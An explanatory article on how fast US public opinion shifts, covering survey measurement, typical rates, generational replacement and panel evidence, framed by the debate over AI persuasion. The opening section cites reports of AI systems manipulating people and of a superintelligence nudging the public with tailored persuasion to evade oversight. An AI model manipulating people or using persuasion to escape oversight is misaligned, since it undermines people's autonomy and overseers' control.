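# How fast public opinion changes on contested issues, and what that implies for AI-driven persuasion

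## How the speed of opinion change is measured

Pollsters define public opinion as the share of a population that gives a particular answer to a particular question. In the United States, they have asked national samples some questions in nearly the same words since the 1930s, so we can compare the results to see how fast a share rose or fell. Approval of a president can drop by forty percentage points in little over a year, but on most questions the national figure hardly changes.

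Political scientists and sociologists collected these series for purposes other than studying artificial intelligence (AI). People who study AI risks have more recently become interested in them because chatbots have become very good at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue for policy positions in text chats. The AI systems shifted people's views more than professional canvassers or elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had three weeks' notice and could win cash prizes. In the study with the debaters, the chats lasted a median of 14 minutes.

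Writers on AI disagree about how far the effect of fourteen minutes with one person extends to a whole country. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes manipulation as a tool for criminals and political actors and, if people lose control of AI systems, as a way for those systems to evade oversight. Kastner, a contributor to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines a superintelligent system nudging people across the internet, with nudges tailored to each person. Others expect the public to be harder to move. In *slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the writer recounts a friend's view that people, unlike software, adapt to new exploits, and that "society resists, pushes back". The writer replies by citing Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as counterexamples.

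Old polls are relevant to the debate over AI-driven persuasion because parties, churches, advertisers and governments have spent about ninety years trying to change the opinions of the same populations. The poll results reflect those efforts along with everything else that happened, so measuring the speed of opinion change from them takes some care.

### Fresh samples and panels

Most of the record of opinion change comes from repeated cross-sectional surveys, in which the pollster asks the same question of a fresh sample each time. The General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC has run in the United States since 1972, mostly works this way. In a panel survey, the pollster goes back to the same people. Datta, O’Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020) explain in *Longitudinal Surveys* that fresh samples allow an estimate of net change only, while a panel also allows an estimate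 of gross change. Net change is the movement in the overall percentage, while gross change counts everyone who switched, in either direction.

Suppose an interviewer asks 1,000 people about a policy and returns to all of them a year later. The standard way to lay out the answers is what the encyclopedia entry *Panel Studies* terms a turnover table:

| | Support, year 2 | Oppose, year 2 | Total, year 1 |
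|---|---|---|---|
| Support, year 1 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Oppose, year 1 | 140 | 460 | 600 |
| Total, year 2 | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

Support rose from 40% to 44%, a net change of four percentage points. But 240 people gave a different answer the second time, so gross change was 24% of the sample. A pollster who surveyed different people each time would see only the totals and might conclude that 4% of the public had changed their minds.

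The 24% figure also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Druckman and Leeper (2011), in *Is Public Opinion Stable?*, point out that someone whose real view lies between 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale may pick 5 one month and 6 the next. These differences go in both directions and cancel out in the total. Their main case is the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. Individuals' answers changed with the wording of the question and typically moved back within weeks, but national support in 2011 was close to its level under George W. Bush.

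With three interviews, researchers can begin to tell a lasting change from a passing one. *Detecting Cultural Change* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) describes a model that predicts a person's third answer from the first two. If the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, the person has probably updated their opinion. If the first two predict it equally well, the person more likely has a settled disposition and keeps returning to it. One weakness of panels is attrition. Some people who complete the first interview never complete a later one, and the people who stay may differ from those who leave (Hillygus and Snell, 2017).

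### Points per year, and the alternative

The simplest measure of speed is net change divided by time. A rise from 40% to 44% over two years is a rate of two percentage points per year. With more than two surveys, researchers usually fit a straight line to all the results and use its slope. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) reports both this slope and the difference between the first and last surveys, because a question with a large total change may not have a steep slope, and vice versa.

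Percentage points have one awkward property, which is that they run out. A share cannot rise above 100% or fall below 0%, so a trend of two points a year has to slow down somewhere. For this reason Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, work in log-odds. For a share *p*, written as a number between 0 and 1,

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

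On the log-odds scale, a rise in support from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, and a rise from 95% to 96% adds 0.23, nearly six times as much. The second increase is larger on this scale because it requires winning over one in five remaining opponents, compared with one in fifty for the first. A steady shift of 0.1 log-odds a year therefore raises support by 2.5 points in the first year if the public is evenly divided, but by less than half a point if support is already at 95%.

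Rosenfeld warns that the log-odds scale can also mislead, because it exaggerates changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to about 91%, though few people would call those changes equal. Percentage points per year are better for describing how a country's opinion changed, as long as the starting level is reported too.

The measured speed of opinion change depends on which dates are compared. In the GSS, approval of suicide for a person with an incurable disease was 39.2% in 1977, 49.0% in 1989, 59.5% in 1990 and 58.7% in 1991. Approval rose by an average of 1.4 points per year from 1977 to 1991, but by only 0.8 points per year from 1977 to 1989. The 10.5-point rise from 1989 to 1990, taken alone, would suggest a sudden change in moral views. Smith, in *Is There Real Opinion Change?*, fitted a trend to the whole series and got estimates in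 the mid-fifties for both 1989 and 1990, so the 1989 sample was probably a little low and the 1990 sample a little high.

End points can also hide a reversal. Rosenfeld cites Gallup polls in which the share of people naming civil rights or race as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50% within 1963 and was back under 20% by 1965. A comparison of only the beginning of 1963 with 1965 would show a modest rise. Support for legal marijuana rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and then climbed steeply. Its rate of change in log-odds since 1988 is about the same as that of support for same-sex marriage, the usual example of a fast change, but its rate since the 1970s is distinctly slower.

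### How large a change has to be

Every poll result carries sampling error, because a sample never matches the population exactly. When an analyst compares two polls, the errors of both count. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ from samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the change has to exceed

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

to pass the usual test, under which chance alone would produce so large a gap only one time in twenty. With 1,000 people in each poll and opinion near 50%, the square root comes to 0.0224 and the threshold to 4.4 percentage points. So the four-point rise in the table above would fail the test if it came from two fresh samples. From a panel it would pass, since interviewing the same people twice cuts the margin to about three points.

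Real polls have more error than the formula predicts. Some groups are hard to reach, so pollsters give more weight to the answers of the members they do reach, and uneven weights add to the error. The design effect is the number by which this multiplies the variance. A design effect of 1.5 raises the threshold from 4.4 points to 5.4, and one of 2 raises it to 6.2. Many published polls leave the design effect out of their stated margins of error, according to the polling firm Langer Research.

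The threshold for a statistically significant change also shrinks as samples grow or opinion becomes lopsided. Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objected on these grounds to a well-known study that had counted only changes of six points or more. Six points is about right for a sample of 1,000 that is evenly split. With 2,000 or more respondents, four or five points is enough, and where opinion splits 90 to 10, a change of two points can be significant. Some of the stability the study found was therefore a result of its six-point threshold.

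The uncertainty in a measured rate of change depends most on the time between polls. The same 4.4 points of error make the rate uncertain by 4.4 points per year if the polls are one year apart, and by 0.44 if they are ten years apart. If opinion moves one point a year, two such polls must be more than four years apart to have an even chance of detecting the change. More polls also reduce the uncertainty. A line fitted through eleven annual surveys of 1,000 people estimates the rate to within about 0.3 points per year. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* similarly recommends trusting a series of polls over any pair.

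### Changes that never happened

A poll's theoretical margin of error covers only sampling error, the part of the uncertainty that a formula can calculate. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American election polls with the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than that margin, rather than the 5% expected from sampling error alone. Some of those misses reflect voters who decided late, and the rest come from how pollsters find people and what they ask.

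Small changes in a question's wording can produce large apparent changes in opinion. Smith, who co-directed the GSS, examined a series from 1977 to 1991 on whether homosexual relations between consenting adults should be legal. Support ran about six points higher when the question included the phrase "in their own homes", and 12 to 19.5 points higher when it included "in the privacy of their own homes". An analyst who missed the extra words would have found a burst of liberalisation followed by a backlash. Three of the 13 readings had to be discarded. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, has a subtler case. Respondents rated "the women's liberation movement" until 1984 and "the women's movement" from 1986. Rosenfeld observes that this difference is enough to produce an apparent change of attitude.

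The same question can get different answers depending on where it appears in a survey. The GSS asks how much confidence people have in a list of institutions, and in the mid-1970s changes in the order of that list, or in its position in the interview, produced five large false shifts in the results. Answers to an item on religious experience shifted by 14.5 points in a year when it appeared alongside questions about the paranormal. Smith examined the 36 largest short-term changes in the GSS up to 1991, out of roughly 2,600 intervals, and attributed ten to measurement alone and two more to a mixture of measurement and events. By his count, measurement explains up to a third of the largest changes, even though the survey's designers take unusual care to keep its questions the same.

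A change in how a survey is conducted can also look like a change in opinion. The pandemic forced the GSS to replace home visits with a web questionnaire in 2021, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Strimling and colleagues found larger shifts than usual between 2018 and 2021, but could not say how much came from the new method and how much from the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol. Pew Research Center found that 61% of the American organisations that published national polls in both 2016 and 2022 had changed their methods in between.

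Finally, each pollster's usual methods push its numbers in one direction. Weekend Reading's *Why Polling Is Opinion Journalism, In One Chart* demonstrates this with figures from two pollsters who were in the field at almost the same time during the 2024 presidential race. A graph labels one pollster's figures "April" and the other's "September", which makes women appear to surge towards Kamala Harris.

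### Four kinds of question

Even if the measurement is sound, it helps to distinguish four kinds of things a question can ask about.

Moral judgements, such as whether suicide is acceptable for the incurably ill, tend to drift in one direction for decades. Strimling and colleagues forecast such opinions more accurately by extending past trends than by assuming no change, which would be impossible if the opinions moved randomly. Policy preferences often drift too, but they can shift suddenly when conditions change. Support for more welfare spending fell from 24.7% in 1975 to 13.9% in 1976 as a recession ended. Support for defence spending rose by about 15 points a year between 1978 and 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran, and then fell almost as fast.

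Feelings toward a country change with the news about it. Liking for Israel changed by 22.8 points in the year of the 1991 Gulf War, and liking for Russia by 11.8 points between 1985 and 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Ratings of performance change even faster. Confidence in the American military rose 27.1 points during the Gulf War year, and approval of the president fell from 67% in January 1973 to 25% in early 1974, as the Watergate scandal unfolded. Smith took most of these figures from a list of the largest changes on record, so they indicate how fast such opinions can change but are little guide to an ordinary year.

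Opinion changes faster on some questions than on others partly because the thing being judged changes. A respondent who approved of the president in 1973 and disapproved in 1974 may have applied the same standards to new facts. The share of Americans who thought their country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5% in 1964 to 56.9% in 1972. Rosenfeld treats this type of question separately because the war had changed between those years. People usually have less news to react to on a moral question.

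Answers to different kinds of question can change differently even on one topic. Between 1988 and 1991, support for legal homosexual relations rose from 35% to 47% and fell back to 36%, while judgements of whether homosexuality was wrong stayed extremely stable. No difference in wording accounts for the swing, and Smith had no explanation for it. A prediction that AI will move "public opinion" by ten points in a year therefore means little unless we know which question it refers to. Such a change would be unremarkable for presidential approval, but approval of suicide for the incurably ill took seven years to move that far at its pace from 1977 to 1991.

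## How fast opinion usually moves

Few opinions sustain a pace of ten points in seven years. Rosenfeld measured 483 attitudes that the General Social Survey had tracked for at least ten years, and 95% of them moved by less than one point per year. Other researchers have examined hundreds of questions using different data and tests, with broadly similar results. National opinion on an ordinary question moves by about a point a year at most, and usually by much less.

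### How often opinion changes at all

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made the best-known count of changes in public opinion. They gathered American survey questions about government policy from 1935 to the late 1980s, excluding presidential popularity. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, report that pollsters had asked 1,128 of these questions at least twice. On 58% of those repeated questions, the share giving an answer never moved by six percentage points or more, the minimum they counted as a change.

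The other 42%, about 470 questions, produced 556 changes, because opinion on some questions changed more than once. Of these changes, 44% were smaller than ten points, 43% were between ten and twenty, and only 13% were twenty points or more. Those largest changes usually took many years. Opinion also seldom fluctuated. Page and Shapiro defined a fluctuation as two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or three changes within four years. They found one in only 31 of the 173 questions with polls close enough together to show it.

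Page and Shapiro called a change abrupt if it ran at ten points per year or faster. According to an online summary of their 1992 book, *The Rational Public* (2010), 41% of the 556 changes were abrupt, and abrupt changes were more common in foreign policy than in domestic policy. The 41% seems to conflict with the evidence above, but an abrupt change doesn't have to be large. A rise of six points between two polls six months apart is a rate of twelve points per year, even if opinion then stays where it is. Any change big enough for Page and Shapiro to count was abrupt if the polls were no more than about seven months apart, so the 41% depends a good deal on how soon pollsters happened to repeat their questions.

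The same summary gives 31% for foreign policy and 12% for domestic policy. These cannot be shares of the same 556 changes, because a weighted average of 31% and 12% cannot be 41%. The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size, because other data show the same direction.

The 58% is probably too high, because the six-point threshold missed some real changes, as Barabas showed. Those changes were all smaller than six points, so counting them makes opinion look more changeable but the typical change smaller.

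The 58% doesn't refer to a fixed period, which is a bigger drawback for anyone interested in speed. It mixes questions that pollsters repeated after a few weeks with questions they repeated after decades.

### Points per year

Smith gives rates of opinion change for two large sets of questions. Smith first tests whether all the readings in a series could be random variation around one constant percentage. If they could not, Smith tests whether they fit a sloping straight line. If they do not fit that either, but the sloping line fits significantly better than a flat one, the series has a "linear component".

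The first set had 137 GSS series, which covered 15 years on average. Of these, 34% showed no significant change, 41% had a linear trend or a linear component, and the rest moved without a consistent direction. Among the series with a linear trend or component, the average rate was 1.1 points per year, and only 6% exceeded 2.5 points per year.

The second set, from Smith's (1989) *Liberal and Conservative Trends in the United States Since World War II*, contains 455 series from more than a dozen survey organisations, all on issues that divide liberals from conservatives. The average trend was 1.3 points per year. Liberal and conservative trends were equally fast, but liberal trends were more than twice as common, so the whole collection drifted in a liberal direction by 0.4 points per year. In the 176 series with readings both before and after 1974, this drift was 0.64 points per year up to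 1974 and then stopped.

The averages of 1.1 and 1.3 overstate how fast opinion moves on a typical question, because they leave out questions with no trend. If those count as zero, the average for the 137 GSS series falls to about 0.45 points per year. Smith also warned that short series with few readings had an outsized influence on the averages for the 455 series.

Rosenfeld dealt with both problems by including every attitude that the GSS had measured at least three times over at least ten years, whether or not it had changed, and fitting a straight line to each. Rises and falls counted the same. Rosenfeld then repeated this for 187 attitudes in the American National Election Studies. In the results below, 90% of the attitudes changed more slowly than the 90th percentile rate.

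| Points per year | General Social Survey, 1972–2016 | National Election Studies, 1952–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 75th percentile | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 90th percentile | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 95th percentile | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| 99th percentile | 1.53 | 1.76 |

At the median GSS rate, opinion takes about 42 years to move ten points. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people would have to be 18 years apart to have an even chance of detecting change at that rate. A few fast-moving questions pull the averages above the medians. The best-known is support for same-sex marriage, which moved 1.76 points per year.

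These rates have errors in both directions. The election studies changed their question wording more often than the GSS did, which creates some false movement and helps explain their higher rates. Sampling error also slightly inflates the lowest rates, because even when opinion on a question is stable, the data will show a slight slope. But a straight line misses any rise that later reversed.

James Davis, who founded the GSS, found nearly the same speed by a different method. His paper *An Almost Generation of Attitude Change As Captured in the GSS* (Davis 1997) tracked 51 measures of attitudes across five periods, from 1972–75 to 1991–94. Nine were practically constant. For the other 42, the typical shift from one period to the next was about three points, and the typical net shift over the two decades was six points, or about 0.3 per year. Four three-point shifts in the same direction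 would have added up to twelve points, so roughly half of the movement cancelled out.

Davis also found little sign that change was speeding up. The median shift from one period to the next was 3.0 points, then 2.8, 2.2 and 4.0. Davis called these attitudes "sluggish", although most people, Davis noted, believe that social change is dizzying and probably accelerating.

Slow change in national opinion does not show that individual people are hard to persuade. In a comment published with Smith's article, the sociologist Allen Barton pointed out that people who have no real opinion and answer at random also produce stable totals. Earlier research had estimated that on some questions, such as the government's role in providing housing, as few as 20% of people had genuine opinions. Barton argued that any real net change has to come from people who hold an opinion or come to hold one. If they are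 a fifth of the public, a national change of one point per year requires a five-point change among them.

If each poll interviews a fresh sample, random answers would not make the totals less stable, because sampling error depends only on the overall percentage and the number of people interviewed. Smith's reply to Barton, that random answers would add noise on top of sampling error, is therefore wrong. Barton's point stands, and the series alone cannot show how firmly people hold the opinions they report.

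### Sudden jumps

Smith lists the 36 largest short-term changes in the General Social Survey, including every shift of at least ten points in one year or fifteen in two. Twelve of them involve measurement. Of the other 24, events were the main cause of 14, four belonged to longer trends, four followed the presidential term or the business cycle, and two had no clear explanation. Those 24 changes amount to about one for every hundred intervals between surveys.

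Half of the 24 concern foreign affairs or the military, which supports Page and Shapiro's finding that abrupt changes are more common in those areas. The 1991 Gulf War accounts for six. Others are ratings of how well institutions are doing, such as confidence in banks after the savings and loan scandals.

Only three of the 24 jumps were on moral or social questions: suicide for the incurably ill, divorce law and the racial integration of social clubs. The jumps on suicide and social clubs were probably sampling error around a steady trend, and Smith had no firm explanation for the one on divorce. Nearly two decades of GSS surveys therefore show no clear ten-point jump within a year on any moral question.

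Opinion can move even faster on questions about current events. The share of people who name a given issue as the country's most important problem can change by more than 20 points within a month, and presidential popularity occasionally swings by 12 to 16 points between polls a week or two apart.

### Subjects that barely move

Some of Americans' most stable opinions are on subjects they argue about constantly. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout 2022) ranked 283 General Social Survey variables, covering behaviour such as newspaper reading as well as attitudes, from most to least changed between 1972 and 2018. Abortion came 237th and gun regulation 251st. Two questions on help for the poor came 167th and 229th, and three on health care ranked between 149th and 227th. A question about whether white people are richer than Black people came last. Happiness, belief in life after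 death and confidence in science also changed relatively little.

Hout's ranking is based on the correlation between people's answers and two dates, the year of the interview and the year they were born, rather than on points per year. The median correlation was 0.18, so the two dates together account for only about 3% of the variation in answers to a typical question. A high rank does not prove that opinion changed fast, because a subject can rank high when the old and the young disagree about it, even if the national figure has not moved. A low rank is better evidence of stability, because it means that neither date made much difference.

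American opinion on abortion barely changed over several decades. In 1972, according to Rosenfeld, 48.9% of Americans thought that a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion. In 2016 the figure was 43.9%, a fall of about 0.1 percentage points per year. Answers to only one of the ten abortion questions in the GSS data changed substantially. The share of people who said that they or their partner would end a pregnancy if the fetus had a serious genetic defect fell between 1990 and 2004.

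Comparing only the end points, however, misses a brief burst of change. In January 1973 the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade*. Between the 1972 and 1973 surveys, support rose by 6.0 to 8.4 points on six abortion questions, and Smith found the rise only among the 85% of respondents who had heard of the decision. All six series moved in a liberal direction before 1974 and in a conservative direction afterwards, as Smith found in the larger study of 455 trends. Rosenfeld cites research by Evans showing that views on abortion also became more polarised, even as overall support hardly changed.

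Opinion can change quickly even on a contested issue such as marijuana. Support for legalising it rose from 36% in 2006 to 65% in 2018, according to Hout's *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018* (2020). That is 2.4 points per year for twelve years, or ten times the median rate. Hout leaves open whether conflict over abortion and guns is the cause or the result of opinion on them changing so little.

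### Gaps in the record

Nearly all of these figures come from the United States. *The Rational Public?*, a Canadian test prompted by *The Rational Public*, covered policy questions from 1941 to 2001 and found Canadian opinion about as stable as American opinion. But Canada is similar to the United States, so the result may not hold in very different countries.

Pollsters also choose which questions to repeat, and Davis conceded that the GSS questions are "not a probability sample of any content universe". These choices could bias the rates in either direction. If pollsters drop a question once nearly everyone agrees, a fast change may leave less than the ten years of data that a study like Rosenfeld's required. If they bring a question back whenever its subject is in the news, the record will overrepresent turbulent periods. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

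Even the largest collections of opinion data are patchy. The 455 series that Smith assembled have readings for only 19% of the years they could have covered. New issues, on which many people have yet to form a view, have no long series, so the usual rates of change are least informative about the opinions that may be easiest to change.

### Typical, fast and extreme rates

The slower rates in this table lasted for years or decades, while the fastest ones each cover a single interval between surveys. The fastest rates cannot continue for long, because at 27 points per year an evenly divided public would become unanimous in less than two years.

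| Pace | Points per year | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.24 | Median of 483 GSS attitudes | Rosenfeld |
| Typical | About 0.3 | Median net shift among attitudes that changed, early 1970s to early 1990s | Davis |
| Typical for questions with a trend | 1.1 to 1.3 | Averages from sets of 137 and 455 series | Smith |
| Fast | 0.97 to 1.43 | Rate that only 5% of attitudes exceeded, in the GSS and the election studies respectively | Rosenfeld |
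| Fast | 1.76 | Support for same-sex marriage, 1988–2016 | Rosenfeld |
| Fast | 2.4 | Support for legal marijuana, 2006–2018 | Hout |
| Extreme | 10 or more in one year, or 15 or more in two | About one GSS interval in a hundred, after removing measurement effects | Smith |
| Extreme | 27.1 | Confidence in the military, 1990–91 | Smith |

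## Generational replacement and changed minds

National opinion could move at its usual pace, about a quarter of a point per year, even if no adult ever changed their mind. Every year some older people die and some younger people turn 18, and if the two groups disagree, national opinion shifts. Sociologists call this generational replacement. Opinion also moves when adults change their minds. Researchers call this within-cohort change because they measure it by following a cohort, the people born in the same span of years, from one survey to the next.

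Firebaugh observes in *Where does social change come from?* that many discussions overlook replacement and assume that public opinion changes because people change their minds. It can also change "because publics change". Replacement doesn't require anyone to persuade an adult of anything, so a rate of change taken from old polls only partly measures how fast persuasion works if it includes replacement.

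### Splitting a change in two

A short formula separates the two sources of change. Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, starts by dividing the adult population into cohorts. Let *s* be a cohort's share of the population and *y* the percentage of that cohort giving a particular answer. The national figure is the sum of *s* × *y* over all cohorts, and its change from one survey to the next is

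$$\Delta\bar{y}_t = C_t + W_t + R_t$$

where

$$C_t=\sum_{\text{staying}}(s_{g,t}-s_{g,t-1})\,y_{g,t-1}+\sum_{\text{entering}}s_{g,t}\,y_{g,t}-\sum_{\text{leaving}}s_{g,t-1}\,y_{g,t-1}$$

$$W_t=\sum_{\text{staying}}s_{g,t-1}\,(y_{g,t}-y_{g,t-1})$$

$$R_t=\sum_{\text{staying}}(s_{g,t}-s_{g,t-1})(y_{g,t}-y_{g,t-1})$$

*C* is the effect of changes in cohorts' shares of the adult population, as new cohorts enter, old ones disappear and the rest grow or shrink. *W* is the change within cohorts, with each cohort's share held at its earlier level. *R* is an interaction, usually small, which is positive if the cohorts gaining share are also moving upwards.

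Keskintürk applies the formula to a GSS question about laws against interracial marriage. Support for such laws fell by about 20 points between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. The table gives the rounded change in percentage points at each step.

| Interval | Total change | Changing mix of cohorts | Change within cohorts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early to late 1970s | −4.5 | −1.8 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
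| Late 1970s to early 1980s | −4.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Early to late 1980s | −4.1 | −2.5 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | −6.9 | −2.5 | −4.3 | −0.2 |
| Whole period | −20.3 | −11.4 | −9.1 | +0.2 |

Generational replacement accounts for 56% of the decline, and change within cohorts accounts for nearly all the rest. The shares varied widely between intervals, however. Almost all of the decline in the late 1970s came from replacement, while a decade later most of it came from change within cohorts.

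The formula assumes that, within a cohort, people on both sides of a question are equally likely to die, migrate or refuse the survey. If supporters of the ban died younger than opponents born in the same years, support within the cohort would fall, and the formula would count the drop as changed minds even if nobody had changed their mind.

### The speed limit on replacement

Suppose that each year 2% of adults die and an equal number of people turn 18. If 80% of those entering the adult population support a policy, and 30% of those leaving it did, then support rises by

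$$0.02\times(80-30)=1\text{ percentage point per year}$$

Generational replacement can raise support for a policy by at most two percentage points per year, and only if every new adult supports the policy and everyone who dies opposed it. Even at that rate, a complete reversal of opinion would take 50 years.

The 2% is an assumption, and it is probably high. If everyone died at 78, each person would be an adult for 60 years, and a population of constant size would replace one adult in sixty, or 1.7%, each year. The ceiling would then be 1.7 points. Immigration and uneven birth rates alter the rate in real populations, but they don't change its order of magnitude.

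The median GSS attitude moves 0.24 points per year. At 2% annual turnover, replacement alone can produce that change if new adults and dying ones differ by 12 points, and gaps of that size between young and old are common. Support for letting homeowners refuse to sell to someone because of race fell faster, from about 65% in 1973 to below 20% in 2024, according to Downey in *You Would Choose Now*. That is roughly 0.9 points per year, which replacement alone could have produced only if the gap had stayed at about 45 points for half a century. Downey attributes changes this fast to a mixture of replacement and changed minds.

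Generational replacement alone would have needed an 88-point gap in support between the generations entering and leaving the adult population to raise support for same-sex marriage by 1.76 points per year. Support for legal marijuana rose 2.4 points per year from 2006 to 2018, faster than replacement alone could produce, so a good many adults must have changed their minds.

Generational replacement is slow but hard to stop. Once young people hold different views from their grandparents and keep them, national opinion will continue to shift for decades, regardless of efforts to persuade the adults in between.

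### Why age, period and cohort cannot be fully separated

The formula sorts change by where it occurs, and the causes are harder to identify. Researchers distinguish three. An age effect comes from growing older, as when a radical acquires property and loses interest in revolution. A period effect comes from events that reach everyone at once, such as a war. A cohort effect is the lasting mark of growing up at a particular time, for example during the Great Depression. The trouble is that a person's age is always the current year minus their year of birth:

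$$\text{age}=\text{period}-\text{cohort}$$

Anyone who knows two of these numbers knows the third, so no survey can vary one while holding the other two fixed.

Suppose support for a policy stays flat within every cohort, and people born in any given year are half a point more supportive than those born the year before. One explanation is a pure cohort effect, in which people form an opinion when young and keep it. Another is that each year of ageing makes people half a point less supportive, while changes in the social climate make everyone half a point more supportive each year. These two effects cancel within each cohort, so the survey results would be the same under either explanation, and more interviews wouldn't help tell them apart. But if the social climate stopped changing, overall support would keep rising under the cohort explanation and level off under the other one.

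This ambiguity affects only steady trends. If the views of people of every age shifted sharply in a single year, gradual effects of ageing or date of birth could not explain the jump.

A single poll often can't show whether a difference between age groups comes from age or generation. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (Gelman, 2008) discusses a 2006 survey in which young adults leaned more Democratic than middle-aged ones. The two generations may have formed different loyalties, or voters may start out as Democrats, move towards the Republicans in middle age and move back later. If surveys from other decades had the same pattern at the same ages, age would be the more likely explanation, although an analyst would still have to allow for period effects.

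Statistical models can estimate age, period and cohort effects separately, but only by adding an assumption that analysts cannot test with the data. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) shows that estimates from GSS answers about happiness depend on which assumption the analyst chooses. Hundreds of articles, possibly thousands, have used this kind of analysis, but the review *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* reports little agreement on how to do it.

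Firebaugh devised a common method for splitting a trend into cohort replacement and within-cohort change, which regresses opinion on survey year and year of birth. The within-cohort part is the survey-year coefficient multiplied by the length of the period, and the replacement part is the birth-year coefficient multiplied by the rise in the average year of birth. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, use this method and caution that age effects end up in both parts.

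Estimates of how much change is due to replacement can depend heavily on the method. In *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, a set of lecture slides, Vaisey (2023) attributes about 85% of the change in opinion on interracial marriage to replacement, compared with the 56% that follows from Keskintürk's figures. Vaisey's model estimates a separate age effect, while the formula behind the 56% does not, and the two estimates may cover different years. Both attribute more than half of the change to replacement, but they differ substantially on how much was left to other causes.

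Comparing cohort differences with age and period effects combined is easier than separating all three. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) do this in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, where they treat age and period effects together as within-cohort change. They predicted people's answers to 56 World Values Survey questions, asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, first from year of birth alone and then from a model that let each cohort change over time. The ratio of the variation that the two models explain is close to 1 if within-cohort change adds nothing. They also asked 802 people how hard their compatriots would find it to discuss each question.

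The harder a topic was to discuss, the more the change in opinion looked like generational replacement. Views on abortion, euthanasia and divorce tended to change this way in countries where they had moved a lot, whereas confidence in institutions changed more within cohorts. For example, confidence in Argentina's courts changed while the country was trying the leaders of its military dictatorship. But sensitive topics did not clearly change less overall. The ratio is also a limited measure of speed, because it describes variation among all respondents rather than movement in the national percentage.

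### Settled dispositions against active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used panels to test whether adults update their opinions or keep returning to settled dispositions. Under active updating, each answer is the previous one plus an adjustment:

$$y_{i,t}=y_{i,t-1}+\nu_{i,t}$$

Under settled dispositions, each answer is a fixed baseline, *U*, plus a passing influence such as the news or a bad mood:

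$$y_{i,t}=U_i+\nu_{i,t}$$

Take someone who answers 2 on a five-point scale and then, two years later, 4. If they have updated, the best guess for the third interview is 4. If they have a settled disposition, both answers are equally good evidence of it, and the best guess is the average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

$$E(y_{i3})=\alpha+\varphi\beta\,y_{i2}+(1-\varphi)\beta\,y_{i1}$$

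The weight φ is the importance of the second answer relative to the first in predicting the third. A value of 0.5 suggests settled dispositions, and a value near 1 suggests active updating. β measures how predictable the third answer is, and it falls to zero if people answer at random. A "settled" disposition can be weak, because someone who barely has an opinion and wavers around the middle of the scale fits the settled model as well as someone with a lifelong conviction.

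Kiley and Vaisey estimated φ for 183 GSS items on attitudes and behaviour, using panels that interviewed the same adults three times between 2006 and 2014. Most estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6. They found no evidence of updating on 75 items (about 40%), including many on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender.

One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of those changes had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, would have repeated their new answer at the third interview by chance. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This count is about half what it should be, because the 129 include some people who really changed. If *x* people changed for good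 and half of the others repeated their new answer by chance, then *x* + (257 − *x*)/2 = 147, which gives 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey count lasting change in less than 1% of the sample on most questions and never more than 5%. The correction would roughly double those figures for other yes-or-no questions.

Some of the items with the most updating were habits that other people or physical objects help to maintain, such as going to church or owning a gun. In other cases, the thing being judged had changed. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ of all, and nearly all of the updating occurred in the panel during which Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush. φ was 0.95 in that panel, compared with 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. All six questions on gay rights also showed updating, at a time when leading politicians were changing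 their positions.

The findings only partly support the idea that young people are more impressionable. Of the 108 items with some evidence of updating, only 22 showed a clear difference by age. Younger people updated more on most of those, and updating on social trust and on identifying as liberal or conservative disappeared after age 30. But older people updated more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because they were the ones facing the decision.

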